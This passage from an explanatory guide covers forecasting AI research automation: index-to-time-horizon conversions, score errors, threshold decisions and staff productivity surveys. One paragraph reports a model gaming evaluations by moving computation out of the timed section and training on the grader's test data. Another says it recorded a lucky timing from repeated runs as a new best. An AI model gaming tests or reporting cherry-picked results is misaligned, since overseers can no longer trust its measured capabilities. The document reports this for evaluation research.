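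The range of 1.86 to 4.3 has since narrowed towards its lower end. METR's November 2026 estimate, which also used unreleased models, was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The ratio also depends on its denominator, growth from 2023 to 2025, which METR warned may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

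### From index points to hours of work

An AECI score of 161 means little by itself, so forecasters often convert index scores into time horizons. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. Their formula gives the horizon in minutes:

horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

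The formula gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5, both close to METR's own figures. Each doubling of the horizon takes ln 2 / 3.69, or 0.19 units of capability. If the formula holds, steady growth in the index is equivalent to the horizon doubling at regular intervals.

*Over eight months of progress in two* applies this idea to Mythos. The forecaster starts from the steepest of Anthropic's slopes, 4.28 times the old rate. Two months at that pace equal about 8.6 months at the old one. Horizons had been doubling roughly every three months since 2024, so 8.6 months should bring about 2.86 doublings. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so Mythos should have one of about 87 hours (12 × 2^2.86), or more than two working weeks.

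The forecaster then calculates that if horizons kept doubling every month, seven more doublings in 2026 would bring the horizon to 11,136 hours, or over five years of full-time work. The article presents this as a hypothetical and concludes that the jump is probably an outlier.

METR's test of an early version of Mythos gave a horizon of "at least 16hrs", with a 95 percent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR declined to give a more exact figure because only 5 of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer. The inferred 87 hours is above the interval, although the final version of Mythos may have been somewhat better than the one METR tested.

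At 80 percent success METR's tasks still worked properly, which makes this the better check. The early version of Mythos had an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 1 hour 10 minutes. That is an increase of about 1.4 doublings, half of what the chain predicts. (The 3 hours 6 minutes is also lower than the figure of about 4 hours used above, so it does less to support an unusually large jump than the comparison with Benjamin Todd's prediction suggested.)

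The weakest step in reaching 87 hours is the first one. The steepest slope depends on two months of data, and it doesn't even match the scores. At 67.4 points a year, two months would add 11 points, but the forecaster read a gain of about 8 from Anthropic's plot, and later about 7 from the plot in the Opus 4.7 card. The article acknowledges the mismatch and suggests that the reading might be off. Converting the gain in points directly, at the old rate of 15.7 points a year, gives much lower horizons:

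| Starting point | Assumed doubling time | Doublings | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest slope for two months | 3 months | 2.86 | 87 hours | 8.5 hours |
| Gain of 8 points | 3 months | 2.0 | 49 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Gain of 7 points | 3 months | 1.8 | 41 hours | 4.0 hours |
| Gain of 8 points | 4 months | 1.5 | 35 hours | 3.4 hours |
| METR's test, early version | | 1.4 (at 80%) | at least 16 hours | 3.1 hours |

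Every row below the first is compatible with METR's interval for the 50 percent horizon, and the four-month doubling time also gives a value close to the measured 80 percent horizon. The conversion from index points to hours therefore held up reasonably well for Mythos, as far as anyone can tell, and the excess came from the slope.

The starting value of 12 hours is also uncertain. Applying 2.86 doublings to the two ends of METR's interval gives a range of 36 to about 480 hours. The 50 percent and 80 percent horizons also don't always rise together. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that METR gave the model a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a record at the time, but an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. A forecaster who converted that model's index score into hours would have got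 a very different impression of its progress depending on the success rate she chose.

### Naam's rescaling

Some doubts about Mythos concern the AECI itself. Anthropic may train its models harder on the skills that its internal benchmarks test, which would inflate their scores compared with an independent index. Mythos looks much less exceptional on Ramez Naam's chart, but the chart still relies on Anthropic's own measurements, so it can't show whether the scores are inflated.

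*Over eight months of progress in two* gives other reasons for caution. Naam said he used a Claude Opus model to convert the scores to the public scale. The forecaster did not check the analysis in full, but noticed that the chart's score for Claude 3 Opus doesn't match the public one, though most of the others do. One wrong score hardly changes the overall impression, but it suggests that nobody checked the output carefully.

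A more basic difficulty is that a linear rescaling can't remove a bend in a trend. Multiplying every score by 0.9 and adding 10, for example, changes the slopes before and after Mythos by the same factor, so Anthropic's models would still show the acceleration. Mythos can look ordinary on the public scale only if the conversion is curved or if the comparison is with a different trend, most naturally that of the best models from all companies. In the second case, both results could be right. Anthropic would have sped up compared with its own past while the industry's frontier advanced at its usual pace, as one would expect if Anthropic had been catching up. The industry's frontier is the more relevant trend for forecasting when anyone will automate AI research, while Anthropic's own record matters more for forecasts about Anthropic.

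### Errors in the scores themselves

These calculations all assume that the scores are right, but some scores have been wrong. In the first version of the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic reported that, of the questions in ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, it had trained the model only on the public training set. In November 2025, it corrected the card to say that it had shuffled the public training and test questions together and trained on a split that included both. It also replaced a plot of scores on the public test set with scores from a semi-private set, which it had not trained on.

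Training on test questions can make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose Model Q in the invented example had seen some of the answers to Middle and scored 95 percent instead of 82. Judged on that benchmark alone, it would look like Model R. Such an error has less effect on an index that includes dozens of other tests than on a forecast based on a single benchmark.

While testing Mythos, Anthropic found a bug in its own evaluation software. The software limited context length, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, to 200,000 tokens (fragments of words), even for models that could handle a million. Anthropic re-ran the tests for Opus 4.6 and updated the model's scores. The corrections did not change any of the company's earlier decisions. If Anthropic had fixed the bug only for Mythos, the gap between the two models would have looked bigger than it was.

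Differences in the test set-up can matter more than differences between models. One of Anthropic's tasks is to make a piece of low-level code run faster. The model works through a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and lets it work in steps. With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 achieved a speed-up of 190 times and Mythos 399 times. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 reached 427 times. Mythos therefore did about twice as well as Opus 4.6 on the standard scaffold, but slightly worse if a reader compares the best published figure for each. Epoch AI runs some of the benchmarks in its index itself, with a consistent set-up, but it collects others from outside sources that generally use different scaffolds for different models.

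Models also cheat. On a task to speed up the training of a language model, Mythos moved the heavy computation outside the timed part of the program. On a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic had not seen either trick in these tests before. It excluded the affected runs, and people reviewed every top-scoring run. These checks make the reported results more trustworthy, but they need to improve along with the models, because if reviewers miss more tricks in newer models than in older ones, the trend will look steeper than it is.

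A company's choice of which scores to report can bias them upward even if no one makes a mistake. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic tested several snapshots of the model from different points in training and used the highest score from any of them. This is the cautious choice for safety, but the best of several noisy results is higher than a typical one, and the gap grows with the number of attempts. With normally distributed noise, the best of five equally good snapshots will score about 1.2 standard deviations above their true level on average, and the best of ten about 1.5. Mythos did something similar in its own work when it re-ran identical code around 160 times and recorded a lucky timing as a new best.

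Many corrections are minor. In June, Anthropic fixed figures labeled with the wrong model's name in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It also corrected the reported effort setting at which Fable 5 did best on one benchmark, from maximum to high. Repeat tests often give similar results. On ExploitBench, which counts up to 16 steps towards a working cyberattack, Opus 4.8 averaged 5.45 over three trials in May and 5.56 over five in July.

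Measurement errors distort the trend mainly when they affect old and new models differently. A flawed benchmark that holds back every model equally has little effect. But if a new model is tested with a better scaffold or a longer time limit, or cheats in a new way, the index will show faster progress. Correcting any single score probably wouldn't account for the 5.8 points by which Mythos exceeded the old trend line, because the index averages over so many tests. A change that affected most of Anthropic's tests at once could account for much of the gap, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice it.

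## Reading tests of research ability and threshold decisions

Developers' safety policies require them to watch for the point at which AI starts to automate AI research, so they test their models on small pieces of that research as well as on general benchmarks. The policies define this point as a capability threshold, a level of ability that requires stronger safeguards, and the company must decide whether each new model has reached it. The tests behind this decision had mostly stopped working by the end of 2025, although the decision looks like the most useful part of a system card for anyone forecasting the automation of AI research.

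### Tests that only failure can settle

Anthropic used to treat its research tasks as rule-out evaluations. It picked tasks that any model capable of speeding up AI research should be able to do. If a model failed one, the company could conclude that the model had not reached the threshold. A model that passed might have reached the threshold or might just have been good at that task.

Bayes' rule shows how such a test wears out. Suppose a forecaster gives a new model a 10 percent chance of being over the threshold, and expects any model over it to pass the test 98 percent of the time. What she learns depends on how many models below the threshold also pass (the numbers are invented):

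| Models below the threshold that pass | Chance of being over it after a pass | Chance after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 18% | 0.4% |
| 98% | 10% | 10% |

When a test is new and hard, both a pass and a failure are informative. Once nearly every model passes, forecasters learn little from another pass, and even a failure is probably a fluke. A forecaster who becomes alarmed because the latest model passed every test should have updated when the first models passed.

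### Pass marks in hours of work

Anthropic expresses its pass marks as hours of human work. A "40-hour" mark is the score that the company considers equivalent to 40 hours of a skilled person's effort on the task. Anthropic gave these results in the Mythos Preview card, using its standard scaffold for the first task:

| Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Pass mark | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
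| Speeding up low-level code (a kernel) | 190× | 399× | 4×, 200×, 300× | 1, 8, 40 hours |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | below 5.3 | 40 hours |
| Speeding up language-model training | 34× | 52× | above 4× | 4 to 8 hours |
| Training a four-legged robot | 21.0 | 30.9 | above 12 | 4 hours |
| Writing a new compiler (complex tests passed) | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% | 40 hours |
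| A second internal suite | 0.612 | 0.65 | 0.6 | not stated |

On the language-model training test, Mythos Preview scored 13 times the test's reference score, which represents at most a day's work. Opus 4.5 had already scored four times the reference. Forecasters can therefore no longer use this test to judge how far any of these models is from doing a researcher's job.

The kernel task has a higher top mark, but scores above it are hard to convert into hours. Going from the 8-hour mark to the 40-hour mark raises the speed-up by only half, from 200 to 300 times. A speed-up of 399 times would represent about 125 hours of work if that relation continued, but about 47 hours if the relation between the 1-hour and 8-hour marks applied instead. The task is also noisy. Opus 4.5 reached 252 times, but its successor, Opus 4.6, fell just short of the 8-hour mark.

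A time horizon depends on many tasks, and only three in the table have a 40-hour mark. Mythos Preview passed two of them, which is too little evidence for some readers' conclusion that its time horizon was at least 40 hours. On METR's wider set of tasks, an early version had an 80 percent time horizon of about three hours.

Mythos Preview fell short only on the compiler task. Under the original logic, that failure should have ruled out the model having reached the threshold. Anthropic did not use it that way, and said that none of these results counted towards its decision. That seems right, since a company could presumably double its pace of research without a model that writes compilers this well. Passing would not have shown much either, because a week of well-specified work is very different from what a research department does.

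An outside test in the same card left more room for higher scores. The testers gave early versions of the models an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five insights. Mythos Preview found four and Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. They had to cut Mythos Preview's experiments short, so it might have done better with more time. Its mistakes were mostly of judgement. It could not tell which of its ideas were good, tested too few hypotheses and drew overconfident conclusions. The testers warned that the problem was unusually well suited to AI because the model could quickly check whether an idea worked.

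### Staff judgement

Mythos Preview had saturated Anthropic's tests, so the company relied mainly on staff experience to decide that the model had not reached the threshold. Staff had used it extensively in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgement after talking to employees and watching how research was going. Anthropic considered the judgement informed but said it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible", because the model did so well on any task clear enough to serve as a formal test.

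Anthropic published examples of the model's mistakes to give outsiders some idea of the basis for its judgment. In one, an employee asked for a tutorial on adapting GPU code to a different kind of chip. The employee found four separate factual errors over 38 turns, and still found errors after twice asking the model to check its facts. In another, the model gave two confident but contradictory accounts of how Anthropic's own API behaves, although a single API call would have settled the question.

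These examples show what kinds of mistakes the model makes but not how often it makes them. Anthropic found them by searching internal problem reports for cases that seemed representative and were easy to share. A forecaster can still compare the examples across cards. Anthropic published five in the Opus 4.8 card in May and labelled two as cases where the model skipped an easy check, the same fault as in the interface example. If Anthropic could find only rarer or subtler failures for later cards, that would be some evidence of progress on the skills that the formal tests don't measure.

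The other part of the decision was about pace, because the capability plot showed progress speeding up. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the advances behind Mythos Preview and concluded that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. The interviews were its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could substantiate least in public. The details were commercially sensitive, though Anthropic shared more of them with outside reviewers.

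Anthropic also pointed out that a jump in a model's scores can only reflect help from earlier models, so the plot can't show how much Mythos Preview will speed up the development of its successors. That is what a forecaster most wants to know.

The card also reports that in the first weeks of internal use, staff credited the model with several major research contributions. When Anthropic looked into each claim, it found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic admits that it mainly followed up positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed. Even so, forecasters should discount the stories that circulate in the week of a release.

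### Right verdict, weak evidence

In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt said that the Opus 4.5 system card provided weak evidence. He agreed that the model was very likely below the threshold for AI research, but said he would have been much less sure from the card alone. His confidence came from METR's time horizons, from assuming that Opus 4.5 was not a big departure from earlier models, and from guesses about evaluations that Anthropic had not fully described.

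Greenblatt's main objection was to the pass mark for the staff survey on which the decision depended. Anthropic would clear the model if a majority thought it could not automate a junior researcher's job and a majority put its speed-up below a factor of three. The model could therefore pass even if a quarter of the staff surveyed believed it could already do the job, which Greenblatt would have taken as strong evidence that it might. He wanted a stricter standard, the exact wording of the questions, respondents who had used the model for more than a week or two, and test tasks that take people a week or two. He thought Anthropic was probably still evaluating capabilities better than other companies, and that part of the trouble was that the problem is hard.

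A commenter challenged the assumption that models usually improve gradually, suggesting that Opus 4.5 may have had far more reinforcement learning than earlier Opus models. A forecaster who trusts a weak system card because of that assumption is most likely to be wrong when a company changes how it trains its models.

METR reached a similar conclusion about the next model, Opus 4.6. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines Anthropic's case that the model posed very little risk of automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report did not establish this, and it would probably have disagreed if it had only the report to go on.

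The case again rested mainly on a staff survey, this time with 16 respondents. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the chance was 40 percent would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. METR recommended adding an option below 1 percent or letting people write in any number.

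Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted as a "no" one participant who never directly answered the question. METR dropped this objection from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR saw no sign that the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had received only summaries of them.

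Two of METR's criticisms concern Anthropic's argument rather than the survey. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for the automation of other sciences, which METR thought was probably right but needed an explicit argument. METR also objected that a company doesn't have to automate research fully to speed it up dramatically. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could become much faster even if people still chose the direction.

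Anthropic takes a different view of that possibility in the Mythos Preview card. It argues that so much talent and computing power already goes into improving models that a dramatic acceleration would require AI able to replace at least many senior researchers, or some extreme specialised ability that staff would notice. Anthropic and METR disagree mainly about how much faster research would go if execution took almost no time or effort. Forecasters who agree with METR should expect the acceleration to start earlier and be less reassured when a developer reports that its model can't replace its staff.

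METR accepted the verdict because of its own test results, and because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Forecasters don't have evidence from public use on the day a card comes out. For Mythos Preview, this evidence accumulated slowly because only selected partners could use the model.

### What the thresholds measure

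Two system cards can contain the same verdict about different thresholds. At the time of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the surveys asked about replacing a junior researcher. By April 2026, Anthropic's policy set a much higher threshold. A model would meet it by replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by dramatically speeding up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic meant this to catch a feedback loop in its early stages, so only acceleration due to AI counts, not a doubling that comes from more staff or computing power.

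Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists another update to this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) gives the current wording. The baseline for a doubling includes both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. It must be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic can also meet the threshold if it expects a doubling it has not yet observed.

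Crossing the threshold by replacing staff is close to reaching the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone. If METR is right about partial automation, a company could cross the threshold well before that by doubling the pace, perhaps even before reaching the Automated Coder (AC) milestone. A forecaster who learns that a company has crossed the threshold therefore has to find out which route it took.

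The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a category called AI self-improvement with two levels, High and Critical. A model is rated High if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, relative to their work in 2024. It is rated Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and the company can sustain that pace for several months.

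Anthropic's threshold probably lies between OpenAI's two levels. Giving every researcher an excellent assistant would raise their productivity, but Anthropic expects that doubling productivity would fall far short of doubling the pace of progress. OpenAI's higher level, a fivefold pace, is well above Anthropic's twofold threshold. So a rating below High from OpenAI would be a stronger claim about a model's limits than "not crossed" from Anthropic, and a High rating would indicate less capability than crossing Anthropic's threshold.

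Companies sometimes reword a threshold as their models approach it. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons used to cover models able to "significantly help" well-supported groups. In April the company conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did so by making people more productive. In May it replaced the phrase with a description of models that can substitute for a scarce kind of human expert. Anthropic considers this a clarification that would not have changed any past decision, and the new text describes the danger better. But a forecaster waiting for Anthropic to announce that a model had crossed the old threshold, as written, would not have seen that announcement before the wording changed.

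### The wording of decisions

"Not crossed" is a best judgement with no probability attached. A company could use it while believing that it had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, or a 40 percent chance. The qualifications around the verdict are often more informative. When Anthropic said that it was less confident about Mythos Preview than about any earlier model, it was effectively reporting its highest probability yet that a model had crossed the threshold. The verdict adds almost nothing for weaker models, because the company can observe that they are no better than one it has already cleared, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8. Opus 5 was a closer case. Anthropic rated its research abilities as comparable to those of Mythos 5 and again found it "not close to substituting" for research staff.

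A plain "no" can also leave out how close a model came to the threshold. In the August risk report, Anthropic said that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated from figures in the unredacted version that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold already, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. A forecaster can treat 1.97 as 2, but Anthropic's statement would also have been true of a factor of, say, 1.3, and the difference between 1.3 and 1.97 could change a timeline by a year or more.

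"Treated as crossed as a precaution" describes a decision about safeguards, which depends on how bad each mistake would be as well as how likely it is. If leaving a dangerous model unprotected would be 20 times as bad as protecting a harmless one, it makes sense to apply the safeguards whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. The phrase may therefore mean only that the company can't get the probability below a few percent. Anthropic uses this approach for well-known chemical and biological weapons. It found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic training make them, and applied the protections anyway.

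Developers that adopt safeguards as a precaution also tend to report less in their system cards. Anthropic says that once it has safeguards in place, it may give less detail on whether a model has crossed the threshold, since less depends on the answer. This is reasonable for safety, but it leaves forecasters with less evidence around the time the capability arrives.

A precaution that a company announces in advance is even weaker evidence. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Anthropic expected to treat future models as requiring a higher tier of protection for autonomy, AI Safety Level 4. Anyone who recorded this as a forecast of capability would have had trouble scoring it, because about three months later Anthropic adopted a new policy that no longer used the levels for its thresholds.

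"Cannot rule out" is a statement about the company's tests as much as about the model. A company may say it because a model came close to a meaningful limit, which is a reason to shorten a forecast, or because every available test is saturated, as in the last row of the invented table, in which case the forecast should barely move. The forecaster has to look up the scores to tell which case applies. In September, the version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for one of Anthropic's manipulation thresholds in a test of running influence campaigns. Anthropic called the result "inconclusive" because the test seemed to be saturated and its targets were simulated people. Another company might have written "cannot rule out" about the same score.

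A verdict on a model also differs from a verdict on a company. The card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, contains an "uncertain" judgement that the model had not met the research threshold. A day later, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, was unconvinced by the card's verdict and discussed it under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here". Anthropic's two statements can both be true, but forecasters who read only the card would have missed the one to investors, which was more important.

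### Success on a company's own tasks

More direct evidence comes from how often AI succeeds at work that a company's researchers need done. OpenAI published a chart of this success rate in September 2026. Such a chart has two advantages over a threshold decision: it gives a number for each period, and real work doesn't run out of hard tasks the way a fixed test does.

Ramez Naam read the chart as roughly flat at 80 percent reliability. If he is right, the agents have not improved much at the level of reliability people need before they stop checking the work. METR's 80 percent horizon, by contrast, more than doubled between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. METR's result is for another company's models on tasks that a program can score, so the two don't directly contradict each other. But people forecasting AC commonly extrapolate METR's 80 percent horizon, and a flat line on real research would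 mean they are extrapolating the wrong measure.

However, the 80 percent horizon can stay flat while agents improve a great deal. Suppose that one task in five fails for a reason unrelated to its length, such as an unclear request or a missing permission. Success can then never exceed 80 percent, even on the shortest tasks, so the 80 percent horizon stays at zero even if agents get better at long tasks and the 50 percent horizon keeps rising. Naam's estimate of OpenAI's 80 percent horizon is far below the 50 percent one. Forecasters can't tell from the gap alone whether failures of this kind are responsible, but they could tell from a breakdown of why the short tasks fail.

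Changes in the mix of tasks could also hide progress. Researchers who come to trust their agents will probably give them vaguer and harder work of the same nominal length, which would hold the success rate down. Staff might also learn which jobs an agent handles well and stop assigning it the rest, which would push the rate up. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have to run its old models on the new tasks or its new models on the old ones.

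## What staff surveys say about AI's effect on productivity

AI companies can also ask their own staff how much the models help them. Unlike a test, a survey doesn't become saturated, and when few outsiders can use a model, a survey may be the only public evidence of what the model does for research. In Anthropic's best-known survey result, staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The figure came from quick answers to an informal poll, and "four times as productive" can mean several things, so it is risky to read it literally as a sign that the automation of coding is very near.

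### Anthropic's surveys

The table converts Anthropic's percentages into multiples, so a productivity gain of 100 percent appears as 2×.

| Model | Respondents | Reported productivity | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | median 2×, mean 3.2× | none thought so |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16, from a wider range of jobs | 1.3× to 8×, median 2×, mean 2.5× | 2 said yes and 3 said likely within three months; none after follow-up, by Anthropic's count |
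| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | not stated | 1 said yes; 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 130, in an opt-in Slack poll | geometric mean about 4× | not stated |

Anthropic took the most care over how people reached their answers in the Opus 4.5 survey. Each participant spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks and taking notes before giving an estimate. Two of them called it a nearly complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats. Most also said they would rather lose the new model than Claude Code, the software through which they used it. Much of the reported gain therefore came from the tool, and a forecaster who credits all of it to the model will overestimate the model's contribution.

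For Opus 4.6, Anthropic included people from general research and infrastructure jobs. It reasoned that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, though people who rarely use a model can't judge it well. The mean fell from 3.2× to 2.5× even though the model was better, so the drop reflects the change in participants more than the change in models. A single answer can also shift the mean of such a small group considerably. One person, who reported a gain of 700 percent, accounts for 44 of the 152 percentage points in the mean gain.

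Some of the Opus 4.6 answers were hard to reconcile. Anthropic contacted five people about their answers on replacement. Some of them had also given very low estimates of how much the model helped with their own work, and others doubted it could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic did not follow up with the five people who gave similar answers about Mythos Preview, but said it suspected that a conversation would have lowered those numbers too.

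The written comments changed less than the multiples did. Staff said that Opus 4.6 couldn't manage a week of ambiguous work alone and didn't understand the organisation's priorities. They made the same two complaints about Mythos Preview, and also mentioned its taste and how it checked its own work. The Opus 4.7 card included a longer survey about Mythos. By Zvi's reading, staff were almost evenly split on whether the model could handle week-long ambiguous tasks, but thought it probably could if the tasks were well specified. Forecasters of the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone can probably learn more from whether those complaints disappear than from the multiples.

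In the June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic summarised the model's research ability by comparing it with the expected trend and with the company's human engineers. Anthropic wrote that the model remained "well below" the engineers.

### The Slack poll

At first, Anthropic published little about the 4× figure except that it was an average, that the company took it seriously, and that it matched the company's own experience. In Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt complained that readers couldn't tell what Anthropic meant by uplift or how much it believed the number. These omissions mattered more than usual because the survey was almost the only direct evidence of how much Mythos sped up research.

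Later in April, Anthropic gave more detail in the Opus 4.7 card. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that 130 employees chose to answer an informal Slack poll. They picked from fixed options instead of entering a number, and the question included a 1.25× uplift as an example. Anthropic warned that quick answers to such a question were unlikely to be reliable, especially since many employees now did different kinds of work than they had with weaker models.

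Each of these features can distort the average. An example figure can act as an anchor, a number that pulls people's estimates towards it even if it is irrelevant. Since 1.25 is well below 4, the anchor would probably have lowered the average, so it can't explain why the average was so high. Fixed options force people to round. If the nearest choices were 2× and 5×, someone who believed 3× would have to pick one, and the average would move if many people rounded the same way. Nobody can estimate this error without the list of options and the number of people who chose each.

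Self-selection is more likely to have raised the figure, because people who are excited about a new model have more reason to answer a poll about it. A sample of 130 has less random error than one of 18, but a larger sample doesn't correct for who chose to answer. Timing may also have mattered, since people who have just received a new model tend to think of the jobs it cut from a day to an hour, and only later notice how much of their week goes to other work.

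The poll's geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* answers, also can't be compared directly with the earlier averages. For answers of 2× and 8×, the geometric mean is 4× and the ordinary mean is 5×. Dividing the 4× for Mythos by the 2.5× for Opus 4.6 suggests that productivity rose by about 60 percent in two months, but the two numbers come from different people, ways of answering and types of average. Using the same type of average for both would make the increase look larger, since the ordinary mean of varied answers is always above the geometric mean, though asking the same people might well make it smaller.

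### Four meanings of uplift

Greenblatt distinguishes four quantities that people may have in mind when they say that AI has made a company more productive:

- **Serial labour acceleration** is how many times faster all staff would have to work, in everything they do, for the company to be equally happy with no AI.
- **Parallel labour acceleration** is how many times more staff, with similar skills and no AI, would be worth as much to the company.
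- **Current work acceleration** is how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- **The share of work done by AI** is a percentage, for example of lines of code.

In an invented example, each member of a research team works 40 hours a week. With AI, each spends 10 hours on code and 30 on meetings, planning and interpreting results, which AI doesn't speed up. Writing the same code by hand would have taken 70 hours. However, extras such as dashboards account for 40 of those 70 hours, and the team would never have built them by hand and considers them worth at most 4 hours of ordinary work.

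| What someone asks | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster is coding? | 70 / 10 | 7× |
| How much longer would last week's work have taken without AI? | (70 + 30) / 40 | 2.5× |
| How much faster would everyone have to work without AI to be as useful? | (30 + 4 + 30) / 40 | 1.6× |
| How many times more staff would be as useful? | Assume that doubling the staff is worth as much as working 1.6 times as fast | 2× |
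| How much of the code does AI write? | Counted from the code | 90% |

All five answers are correct. The parallel figure is higher than the serial one because new colleagues have to coordinate, and some work can't be divided among them. People on this team are 1.6 times as productive in the sense that matters most for a forecast. The 90 percent figure is the easiest to misuse, since it seems to mean that people do a tenth of the work and are therefore ten times as productive.

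Current work acceleration rises whenever AI makes low-value work quick enough to be worth doing. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The speed-up for the whole week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9×, even if the website hardly matters. That is close to Anthropic's 4×. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys may have answered by estimating how long their present tasks would have taken without AI.

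Greenblatt's best guess for the serial labour acceleration from Mythos was about 1.55×, or 1.75× for research engineering alone. He had low confidence in this, but believed that Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in detail would put it closer to 1.5× than to 4×. In a February interview, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had put the total speed-up from coding models even lower, at perhaps 15 to 20 percent, up from about 5 percent six months before. That same month, at least half of the Opus 4.6 respondents reported a gain of 100 percent or more. Amodei and his staff could both be right if he was describing the company's overall output and they were describing their own tasks.

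Individual gains can also be real but larger than the company's overall gain. Suppose half of a team writes experiments and the other half reviews them, and the reviewers could handle 1.5 times as many as they used to receive. If AI makes the writers four times as fast and does nothing for the reviewers, a survey will give a geometric mean of 2×, but the team will complete only 1.5 times as many experiments. The team could complete more by moving some writers to reviewing, but companies often take a while to reorganise, and a better model may arrive before they finish. Forecasters would also have to convert a correct figure for serial labour acceleration into a rate of AI progress, which also depends on computing power.

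### Trials and surveys outside the companies

The best-known check on self-reports is METR's randomised trial of early 2025. METR randomly chose which tasks 16 experienced software developers could use AI for. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, though they believed it had saved them time. METR says their estimates of AI's effect on their working time were, on average, 40 percentage points too optimistic.

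The slowdown result is out of date, since the developers used tools from early 2025 and most had little practice with them. The misjudgement may have outlasted the slowdown, because it concerns people rather than models. According to METR, this is still the only study that compared a survey and a field experiment on the same people with the same measure. Sixteen developers are too few to establish how much Anthropic's researchers would overestimate AI's effect on their productivity. People who have since worked with coding agents every day may have become better judges, but employees of an AI company have more reason than most to believe in its product.

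METR later estimated a speed-up of 1.04× to 1.2× with AI tools from late 2025. These figures are probably too low because the sample misses the people and tasks with the largest gains. A randomised trial requires developers to do some of their tasks without AI, and those who gain most from AI are the least willing to agree. Those who do take part can leave out tasks they would hate to do by hand. Trials also become more expensive as AI improves, since developers must be paid for the extra hours they spend working without it. The most trustworthy method is therefore becoming harder to use, and forecasters will have to rely more on surveys.

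METR tried to design a better survey, which it ran from February to April 2026 and published in May. It asked 349 technical workers, among them engineers, researchers, academics and founders, about the value of their work as well as its speed. Speed is what most people naturally think of, but value comes closer to what an employee contributes to AI progress. The median respondent reported a speed-up of 3×. For value, METR asked three questions:

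- How many months would it have taken you without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of you without AI would your team have to hire to replace you?
- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

The medians ranged from 1.4× to 2×. METR intended the answers about months and fractions to be roughly equivalent, but they differed noticeably. It also expected people to name a larger number of copies than months, for the same reason that parallel acceleration exceeds serial, but did not clearly find this. Respondents apparently didn't distinguish these quantities as sharply as Greenblatt does, so a company that asked about serial labour acceleration instead might still get a similar mixture of answers.

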